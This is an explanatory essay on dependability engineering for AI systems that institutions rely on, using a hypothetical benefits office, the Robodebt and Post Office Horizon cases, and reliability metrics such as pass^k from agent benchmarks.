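# Dependability engineering for AI systems used as institutional infrastructure

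## What dependability means and when an AI system becomes infrastructure

Dependability engineering covers how to build and run systems that people can justifiably rely on, and how to tell whether a system meets that standard. It developed around computers, and engineers apply it to systems such as aircraft controls, railway signalling and nuclear plants. They assess how often a system's service goes wrong over months and years of use, how badly and for how long, and what evidence supports the claim that this is tolerable. Courts, hospitals, banks and benefit offices now run part of their routine work through AI systems, and the same questions apply to those systems.

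*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, begins its history of the field in July 1834, with an article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating engine. Lardner advised catching mistakes by giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", who were then people, and preferably having them use different methods. The electronic machines of the late 1940s and early 1950s had unreliable parts, so their builders ran two units and compared the results, or ran three and took a vote. Meanwhile, John von Neumann, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon developed theories of how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined this masking of faults with practical methods of detecting, diagnosing and recovering from them, and called the result fault-tolerant systems. Professional groups on the subject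 formed in 1970 and 1980, and Jean-Claude Laprie brought their terms together in 1985.

### The vocabulary

The standard definitions come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A system is anything that interacts with other things across a boundary, and it can include people and organisations as well as machines. Its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect state inside the system that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This definition is deliberately tentative because any cause has causes of its own, and anyone naming a fault has to decide how far back to trace them.

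Correct service means doing the intended job, which is not always the same as following the written specification. If the specification for a benefits system leaves out foster-care payments, and the system follows it exactly and turns people away as a result, the service has still failed them, and the fault is in the specification. Often nobody recognises such a failure until its consequences appear, and people may still dispute whether it was one.

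Avižienis and colleagues define dependability itself in two ways. The original definition is the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust, with the stress on "justifiably": a good record that nobody has examined does not qualify. Their alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They added it because every real system fails sometimes, and a definition has to leave room for a system that fails and is dependable all the same. Dependability covers five attributes:

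- Availability is readiness for correct service. In practice engineers often measure it as the share of time in which people can use the service.
- Reliability is the continuity of correct service, expressed as a probability over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, its stored data included.
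- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

Security overlaps with this list. It combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, and it brings in people who attack the system on purpose.

The attributes can conflict. A system that halts whenever something looks doubtful is safer but less available, and better engineering does not remove the need to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

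### From a misread payslip to a refused claim

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses an AI system to read claimants' documents, work out what each person is entitled to, and issue the decision. The office decides 2,000 claims a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 500,000 a year. Without checks, the system gets 2% of them seriously wrong, for instance by refusing someone who is entitled to the money. That is 10,000 seriously wrong decisions a year, or 40 every working day.

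The same 2% rate of serious mistakes gives very different reliability figures depending on the unit. For a single claim, the probability of a decision without a serious mistake is 98%. For a whole day of 2,000 claims, it is 0.98 to the power of 2,000, or about 3 in a billion billion, if the mistakes are independent of one another. An office of this size should therefore expect serious mistakes every day. Its service can be called dependable only under the alternative definition, which requires somebody to decide how many wrong decisions, and of what kind, are acceptable.

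One of the 40 starts with a claimant's payslip that shows £800 for the month and, in the next column, £9,600 for the year so far. The AI model takes £9,600 as the monthly pay. The model's service is to deliver income figures, so delivering a wrong one is a failure at the level of the model. The cause is some weakness left over from training, which lay dormant until a payslip with that layout arrived.

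One level up, the office's claims system stores the figure in the claimant's record. For the claims system, the model's failure is a fault, and the false income in the record is an error. The error does not affect the claimant if the benefit does not depend on income, or if a caseworker corrects the record for some other reason before it is used. If the system applies the income limit and sends out a refusal, the office's service has failed. A housing charity that accepts a benefit award as proof of low income will then turn the same person away, and for the charity the office's failure is an external fault.

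Avižienis and colleagues give the general rule that the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it, and the failure of a system is an external fault for every other system that receives its service. This rule prevents a good deal of confusion about failure rates. The supplier of the model may quote a rate of misread documents, while the office needs a rate of wrong decisions. The two rates are not interchangeable, because some misreadings do no harm and some wrong decisions come from applying an outdated rule to a correctly read payslip.

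Engineers call a fault solid if they can trigger it again at will by repeating the same input. A model that misreads one employer's payslip layout is likely to have something close to a solid fault. Its wrong refusals then fall repeatedly on that employer's staff instead of being spread evenly over the population, and a claimant who reapplies with the next month's payslip may be refused again.

The engineering task depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) puts "What is the system?" first among its questions about AI safety frameworks. If the boundary encloses only the model, the task is to make it read payslips better. A boundary around the whole office also takes in the caseworkers, the tax records, the wording of the refusal letter and the appeals desk, each of which can stop a misreading from becoming a refusal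 or let it through. Their short position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), criticises a shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". For an institution, safe use is surely the question to ask first, since claimants deal with the office and never with the model. A very poor model would still make the office fail, however well the rest worked.

### Four states and the ways between them

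Redrawing the chain from fault to failure as a set of states helps show where an engineer can intervene. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses four states: working, in error, failed safely and failed unsafely. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995), which came out of a European project that applied methods from software to hazardous industrial plants, presents an earlier version with five. The extra state is a perfect system, one with no faults, and no one could confirm that a large trained model is in that state.

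Each move between states has its own strategy. The right-hand column applies them to the invented office.

| Move | Strategy | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Working to error | Prevent and remove faults, or keep away inputs that trigger them | Cure the misreading of that payslip layout, or route such payslips to staff |
| Error back to working | Detect the error and correct it in time | Compare the income figure with tax records before the decision goes out |
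| Error to safe failure | Make the system stop in a way that does little harm | Hold the claim for a caseworker and keep any existing payment running |
| Error to unsafe failure | Block it by the other strategies, and estimate how often it still happens | A refusal reaches a claimant who is entitled |

How often the system moves from working to error depends partly on how many faults it has. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that it also depends on the size of each fault, meaning how many different inputs trigger it, and on how often those inputs occur in use. A fault that no input triggers has no effect on reliability. If a large employer switches to new payroll software in April, the inputs change, and the office's rate of wrong decisions can jump even though nobody has altered the AI system. A reliability figure therefore means little without its operational envelope, the stated users, inputs,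 tools and conditions for which it holds.

Recovery from an error depends partly on the system's design and partly on what Bishop and Bloomfield call "grace time", the interval in which an error can exist without doing damage. In a chemical plant, the process determines much of this interval, but an office can create its own by holding decisions overnight before sending the letters. This gives every check some hours to work, but delays everyone's letter by a day.

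Safe failure is harder to define for an office than for a railway. When a signal fails, it can show red, which stops the train and leaves the passengers late but unhurt. Stopping a benefits claim may be unsafe, because the claimant may have no other money. Holding the claim is safe if the claimant already receives payments that continue in the meantime. For a first-time applicant with no money, it is safe for a few days at most, after which the delay itself causes harm. An office that adopts the engineering rule "when in doubt, stop" therefore has to specify for whom stopping is harmless and for how long.

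Separating the moves also shows that an office can bring down the 10,000 in more than one way. Halving the model's errors would cut the total to 5,000, as would leaving the model alone and catching half of its errors before the letters go out. An office that did both might expect 2,500, but only if the check caught as large a share of the improved model's errors as it did of the old one's. That is doubtful, because the errors that survive an improvement may well be the strange or plausible-looking ones that a checker also misses.

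Bloomfield and Rushby would surround an AI component with simpler components, or guards, that engineers can understand, rather than rely mainly on the approach in the top row of the table. Classical assurance of a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of how it behaves, which they consider out of reach for machine learning. Any office can also treat the whole system, including the guards, as a black box and estimate its rate of unsafe failures from tests and operating records. The estimate does not explain why the system fails at that rate, and it holds only while the conditions under which the office collected the data persist.

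### When a system becomes infrastructure

Most office software does not justify all this effort. It becomes worthwhile when an AI system turns into institutional infrastructure, meaning that the institution's routine work depends on the system, so its loss or corruption stops or distorts what the institution does. Four questions help to tell whether that has happened. They are rules of thumb and do not come from a standard.

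- Is its use routine? Work passes through the system on an ordinary day, whether or not a particular member of staff feels like using it.
- Does it have many dependants? Large numbers of people, or other services, act on what it produces.
- Is it costly to replace? If the system disappeared tonight, the institution could not do the work some other way by tomorrow.
- Do the people affected lack an easy exit? They cannot take their case to a competitor or opt out of the system.

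The routine-use and replacement questions reflect an idea from the study of roads, sewers and similar networks, that infrastructure tends to go unnoticed while it works. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies this idea to cities, arguing that AI systems become embedded in administrators' daily work and that the resulting dependence is hard to reverse, especially when a vendor controls the system. This argument is conceptual, not an estimate of how many agencies are stuck in this way, but it explains why an institution may discover its dependence only during an outage.

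Whether people can leave a system changes what it means to trust it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and add that people may accept it unthinkingly, or even unwillingly when they have no alternative. A shopper who dislikes a retailer's chatbot can buy elsewhere, but a person who needs housing support has only one office to apply to. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), which proposes a way to assess whether public bodies are ready to deploy AI, describes patients and welfare recipients as having little view of the systems that shape decisions about them and the least recourse when those systems fail. If the people harmed by failures can neither see them coming nor leave, the institution has to watch for failures on their behalf.

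Some caseworkers in the invented office have an AI drafting assistant that suggests wording for letters. They use it when they like and rewrite what they dislike, and when it is down they type the letters themselves and go home a little later. By contrast, the answer to all four questions is yes for the system that decides claims. If it stops, 2,000 people a day get no decision, and the office may no longer employ enough staff to decide their claims by hand. It is worse if the system keeps running on corrupted data, because the letters still go out on time and look normal.

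The contrast is less clear for tools that inform officials rather than draft letters or decide claims. Such a tool can be part of the infrastructure even when a human makes the final decision. The British government, for example, has been developing Consult, which extracts themes from the public's responses to consultations and presents them to policymakers on dashboards. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) argues that tools of this sort influence public decisions through the evidence they produce, even where a human makes every decision. To see how much that evidence could vary, Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy against human coders stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different topics under different set-ups, and the two largest topics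 changed places in three of the eight. The five most common topics remained the same throughout, so a reader would have got the broad picture right. The questions date from 1997 to 2008, and the sorting did not inform any actual policy. Still, an official who allotted money or attention by rank would have acted on an order that depended on somebody's choice of prompt.

A tool can become infrastructure without anybody deciding that it should. Avižienis and colleagues treat dependence as a matter of degree, ranging from complete independence to the point where any failure of one system causes the other to fail. A drafting assistant starts out as a convenience, but an office comes to depend on it more as managers raise the daily quota of letters because the assistant makes them quicker to write, new recruits never learn to write one unaided, and the old templates go out of date. An office that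 is unsure how dependent it has become could switch the assistant off for a day and count how many fewer letters get written.

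## Why institutions need more than a capable system

An institution that depends on an AI system has to know more about it than how good its typical answer is. The argument for this starts from four features of institutional work:

- Institutions repeat the same kind of decision many times, so a small rate of failure harms a large number of people.
- They must treat like cases alike, which rules out one answer for the claimant who phones and another for the claimant who writes.
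- They must give reasons for their decisions and put the wrong ones right.
- Many of the people they deal with cannot go elsewhere.

A high average score may not show who the failures affect or how long they last before somebody stops them. This is already a practical question for governments. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that every level of Australian government increasingly uses automated decisions and AI. Human services account for about a third of the country's government spending, and many countries chose social security as an early target for automation.

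Five well-known cases put the argument to the test. Two involve conventional software with no AI in it.

| Case | What failed | Who exposed it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post Office Horizon, Britain | Conventional accounting software | Subpostmasters accused over false shortfalls | About 20 years, from the rollout in 1999 to a High Court ruling in December 2019 |
| Robodebt, Australia | Conventional data-matching with fixed rules | Benefit recipients, welfare groups and journalists | About three years, from full rollout in September 2016 to November 2019 |
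| New York City's business chatbot | AI-generated advice on city rules | Reporters | Five months to exposure, after which the city kept it online |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A chatbot's advice on fares | The passenger | About 15 months, from the conversation to the ruling |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government | A consultancy report written partly with AI | An academic who read it | About three months |

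### How Robodebt produced false debts

The scheme popularly known as Robodebt began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. The department's computers compared the yearly earnings employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings people declared while on benefit. A mismatch had long been a reason to check someone's file, but under the new scheme it could become a debt without anyone checking.

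*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces long extracts from the official inquiry's report, describes how the system calculated debts. If a recipient did not explain the mismatch, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year. The system raised a debt wherever the averaged income exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit.

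Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year. Averaging puts A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. A classmate who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and declared it, would owe nothing. The scheme was consistent in the sense that it applied the same arithmetic to both students, but it treated people with different fortnightly incomes as though they were the same. An expert who reported to the inquiry points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially unlikely to have stable earnings across a tax year, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

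Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most cases would default to averaging. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme had debts based on averaged earnings, 99,404 of them. The inquiry, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying these debts.

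Ministers expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. A further settlement in 2025 took the total to A$2.4 billion.

### A fault in the requirement

The online system had many ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Nobody had tested the screens on users. But fixing all of these faults would still have left a system that raised debts with no legal basis, because it was designed to average income, while Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

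According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A minute to ministers in February 2015 included the department's view that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

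So Robodebt largely did what its designers built it to do, and the fault that mattered was in the requirement. Carney cites Paul Henman's verdict that it was not a "techno-failure". The averaging met its specification but failed on an enormous scale to do what the government claimed it was doing, which was recovering money that people owed. A more capable system would not have helped, because an AI model that read every employer's return without a mistake would have fed better figures into the same unlawful calculation.

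### Giving reasons and correcting mistakes

The people who received Robodebt notices were best placed to spot the error, but the department made it hard for them to do so. The notices did not explain the calculation. Recipients had to disprove debts going back as much as five years, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

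Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous rulings by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging while the scheme carried on. Each ruling corrected only the appellant's case, so the rule stayed in place for everyone else. In December 2016, the country's main body for community services wrote to the minister explaining why averaging gave false results. The inquiry concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

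One of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to senior officers. Overturning a decision repairs one failure, but the institution also needs a way to trace that failure to the fault that caused it, an idea familiar to engineers.

The British Post Office lacked such a route for two decades. Faults in Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran those branches liable. Around 1,000 people faced wrongful prosecution, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Even rare software errors can cause this kind of harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a week and the software wrongly shows a shortfall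 one time in 10,000. That would produce about 52 false shortfalls a year, each of which would look like theft to an investigator who trusts the computer.

How an institution treats the person who says "the computer is wrong" can therefore matter more than the system's failure rate. In the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, Sir Wyn Williams concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors (The Independent, *The Post Office scandal in numbers*). He also found that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal (BBC, *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*). The Post Office admits that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, *We apologise unreservedly*).

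Undoing the damage has taken years more. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of claims, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that reviews of those cases were still delayed in July.

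Neither group could easily opt out. A subpostmaster who distrusted Horizon had to keep using it or give up the branch. In Australia, the department could deduct a supposed debt from someone's current benefit or tax refund.

### Chatbots and generated reports

The three newer cases did far less damage. New York City launched its chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site, found answers saying that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. An owner who followed this advice from the city government would have broken laws that the same government enforces.

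Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a death in the family and read in its reply that passengers could claim the discount after travelling. The airline's web page gave the opposite rule, so passengers could get different answers depending on where on the site they looked. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and awarded Moffatt about C$800, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may not have used a language model.

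Deloitte's report for the Australian government cited works that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). The report examined the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded part of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed. That may be right, but some of the sources that appeared to support the original report's reasoning did not exist, so readers could not have used them to check it.

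Better models may well make fewer mistakes of this kind, but somebody must also be able to trace the mistakes that remain. In Robodebt, lawyers could point to the rule at fault and a court could stop its use. Generated text often has no such rule to strike out, and changing the prompt may change the answer, as it did in Yorke's sorting experiment.

Five cases remembered because they went wrong cannot show how often such systems fail. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates, because the reports do not record how many uses went right. The five cases are better evidence about how failures are corrected. In every one, the pressure to correct the failure came from outside the organisation that ran the system or issued the report. *When the AI Is Ready, But the Institution Is Not*, a post about AI projects in public bodies, recommends establishing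 before launch who has the authority to pause or stop the system. In Robodebt, many people could see the problem by 2017, but those with the authority to stop the scheme defended it.

### The comparison with human officials

Human officials also make mistakes, so an argument that requires AI to be perfect would rule out human officials too. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* records the case that automated decisions could be quicker, more accurate and more consistent than those of officials. The 10,000 seriously wrong decisions a year in the invented benefits office should therefore be compared with the number caseworkers would make. If caseworkers would get 3% of claims seriously wrong, they would make 15,000 such decisions a year, and keeping the AI out would harm 5,000 more people annually.

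The office can make that argument only if it has measured the 3%. It could draw a random sample of old claims, remove the decisions, and have two experienced officers decide each claim independently. How often they disagreed would also show how many claims have no single right answer. Staff and the AI have to be compared on the same mix of claims, using the same definition of a serious mistake. If staff now handle only the awkward cases that the AI passes on, their error rate will look worse than it was when they handled everything.

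Even a fair comparison of error rates can mislead, because it leaves out whether the mistakes are later corrected. Suppose colleagues and claimants catch 60% of the caseworkers' mistakes within a month, partly because a claimant can ring the person who signed the letter, leaving 6,000 of the 15,000. If they catch only 30% of the AI's mistakes, 7,000 of the 10,000 remain, so the AI makes fewer mistakes but leaves more people with a wrong decision. These percentages are invented too, but a gap like this is plausible. Robodebt removed the compliance officers who used to contact recipients and ask what had happened.

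Checking also makes claimants wait longer. Holding every decision for one extra day adds 500,000 days of waiting a year. Suppose the extra day lets the office catch half of the 10,000 wrong decisions, each of which would otherwise have taken 60 days to reverse on appeal. The check then saves 5,000 times 60, or 300,000 days, so total waiting still rises by 200,000 days a year.

Holding only the riskiest tenth of claims adds 50,000 days of waiting. If the office catches 2,000 mistakes in that tenth, it spares claimants 120,000 days without money, well over twice as many. This count is crude, because a day without money after a wrongful refusal probably hurts more than a day's wait for an award, unless the person waiting has nothing to live on either. But an office has to count the time people spend in the queue when it justifies a check or postpones an AI system that would have shortened the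 queue.

### Harm that reliability does not prevent

A dependable system can still carry out a bad policy. If engineers had fixed Robodebt's crashes and duplicated earnings in 2016, the scheme might have drawn fewer complaints and lasted longer. One reply is that engineers should judge failures against what people are legally entitled to, regardless of the specification. By that standard, every unlawful debt was a failure, and no software improvement could have made the scheme acceptable.

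I think that reply is right but incomplete, because somebody has to do the counting, and the government that ran Robodebt was looking for savings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit such systems. Carney is less hopeful about outside control. Tribunals, ombudsman offices and other checks almost all failed during Robodebt, and he argues that later reforms have restored the means of correcting individual decisions but neglected systemic harm.

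The problem would have been harder if averaging had been lawful. Parliament could in principle have made it so by changing the law retrospectively, and the debts would have been just as cruel to a student who had declared every dollar. An engineer can report how many people a policy harms and refuse to work on it, but cannot use failure rates to show that a lawful and precisely specified policy is wrong.

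Law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) object more broadly in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI damages civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press "even in its most optimal deployments". They argue that staff who hand skilled tasks to AI lose the skill. Automation also removes the points at which people would have stopped to argue about a decision, and it replaces the everyday dealings between colleagues that sustain a shared purpose.

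On this view, a benefits office whose AI made no wrong decisions could still decay in ways that would not appear in a failure rate. After ten years, perhaps nobody there could explain why the income limit has the exceptions it has, or would notice that a new pattern of work had made the limit unfair.

Hartzog and Silbey quote a contrary proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would allow AI into a bureaucracy if human lines of accountability stay clear, the staff who use the system can verify that it works, and the bureaucracy keeps its legitimacy and its capacity for stewardship. Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI could even make an organisation more transparent under those conditions. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people with strong incentives to make money or finish the job as fast as possible often weaken or distort such safeguards, and that it is unreasonable to expect everyone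 to resist the shortcut indefinitely.

Robodebt supports Hartzog and Silbey on this point. The officer's call to a recipient checked the figures and also gave someone a chance to notice that the rule was wrong, but the department removed it to save money. Horizon fits their account less well. Managers, investigators and lawyers had two decades to stop and argue, with no AI to do their thinking for them, yet the prosecutions went ahead. Hartzog and Silbey's argument is largely conceptual, and an argument of that kind cannot establish their conclusion that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions.

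Engineering can address part of their worry. Staff who have forgotten how to decide a claim cannot check the AI's decisions or take over when it stops. An office can test for this by giving staff a batch of claims to decide without the AI. It is much harder to test whether they still argue about what the rules are for.

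## How dependability differs from capability research and model evaluation

An office choosing an AI system to decide claims will mostly find two kinds of information about it. Capability researchers report what a model can do at all, often when given ample time and repeated attempts. Model evaluators report how it scores on a fixed set of test tasks, under the same conditions for every model. The office also needs to know how often its own service will fail once claimants depend on it, and what will happen to them when it does.

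| | Capability research | Model evaluation | Dependability engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model do this at all? | What does it score on this test? | How often does the service fail, and with what result? |
| Object of study | The model at its best | The model with a standard set of tools | The model, the office's software and records, the staff and the appeals desk |
| Invented result for the benefits office | It can work out a claim that involves two countries' pension rules | It decides 98% of 1,000 test claims correctly | The office sends out 40 seriously wrong decisions a day, and half of them stand for over a month |

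Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed. An evaluator who tested only how well the model reads documents could easily miss this problem. Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person, although this would score zero on a test that gives marks only for right answers.

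### One success in five, or five out of five

Programmers who use AI to write code can generate ten versions of a program, run automatic tests on all of them and keep one that passes. Because one success is enough, researchers in that field report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A claimant gets only one decision, and the office deciding the claim has no automatic test for picking the best of ten. For this kind of work, *τ-bench* (2024), which tests how AI systems handle requests from simulated customers, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

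If a model succeeds at a particular task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The corresponding formula for pass^k, which *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets out task by task, is pᵏ. The average over tasks comes last, and this order matters. Two systems that both succeed 90% of the time can have very different values of pass^k:

| System | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
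|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails any task one time in ten, at random | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the power of 5. The system with random failures ranks higher on pass@5, and the one with fixed failures ranks higher on pass^5.

Random and fixed failures would give the benefits office the same number of wrong decisions, 40 a day at its 2% rate, but the remedies differ. Suppose the office runs every claim twice and sends a claim to staff whenever the two answers disagree. If the failures are random, staff receive about 78 claims a day, and both runs are wrong on fewer than one claim a day. If the failures are fixed, the two runs always agree and all 40 wrong decisions go out. However, the office can trace a fixed failure to a cause such as a payslip layout and send payslips with that layout to staff from then on. Random failures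 have no such pattern, and they can give two claimants with identical papers different answers.

Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. Suppose four of five runs succeed on one task. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. In general, with s successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(s, k) / C(n, k) and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

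When k is large, pass@k measures capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) interprets it as showing whether a model can ever produce a correct answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as solutions that the model can produce but does not produce consistently. The same paper also notes that pass@k does not predict or limit what the model could do after further training.

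The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI models 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model from Google succeeded at least once on 19 tasks, compared with 17 for one of Anthropic's Opus models. But Opus succeeded on all eight attempts at six tasks, while Gemini did so on none. With only 25 tasks, the two-task difference in the first comparison could easily be due to chance.

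Two of the newest models show the same reversal on programming tasks written by experts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. A single attempt at a randomly chosen task is slightly more likely to succeed with Opus, which earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs against 23.4% for Astra. The paper suggests that a user who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra's reliability, which holds if the user has found out beforehand which tasks Astra gets right.

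### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control, and defines twelve metrics for them. The paper applies these metrics to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases and web browsers. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

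| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one would have to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls from 1 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
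| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Wording | The same ratio after paraphrasing the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, among tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
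| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that had one |

For outcome consistency, a task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. A task that succeeds in four runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the score means little without the success rate.

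Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but an office that wants staff to check the riskiest claims needs to distinguish them. If the benefits system attaches a confidence of 98% to every claim and decides 98% of them correctly, its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. But they don't discriminate between riskier and safer claims, so the office cannot use them to choose which 200 of the day's 2,000 claims to check.

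Rabanser and colleagues also compute an overall score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and measure predictability by the Brier score alone. This can overrate the predictability of accurate systems. The benefits system in the last example would get a Brier score of about 0.98, although its confidence figures are useless for choosing claims to check.

The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score is 1 minus the product of two factors: the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits violations of medium severity (0.5) in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.98, the same as one that commits violations of the highest severity (1.0) in 2% of tasks. An institution would want to see frequency and severity separately.

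### What the tests on 15 models found

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require a general-purpose assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The second was airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 that had passed verification.

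Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model had a setting for randomness, the team turned it to zero, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then changed the conditions:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task, complete with the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- A program renamed data fields and reformatted dates and times.
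- Another program injected tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with a probability of 20% per call.
- When an agent had finished, the team asked it for a number from 0 to 100 expressing its confidence in its answer.

Overall reliability rose only a little across the two years of releases. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The separate dimensions of reliability changed unevenly.

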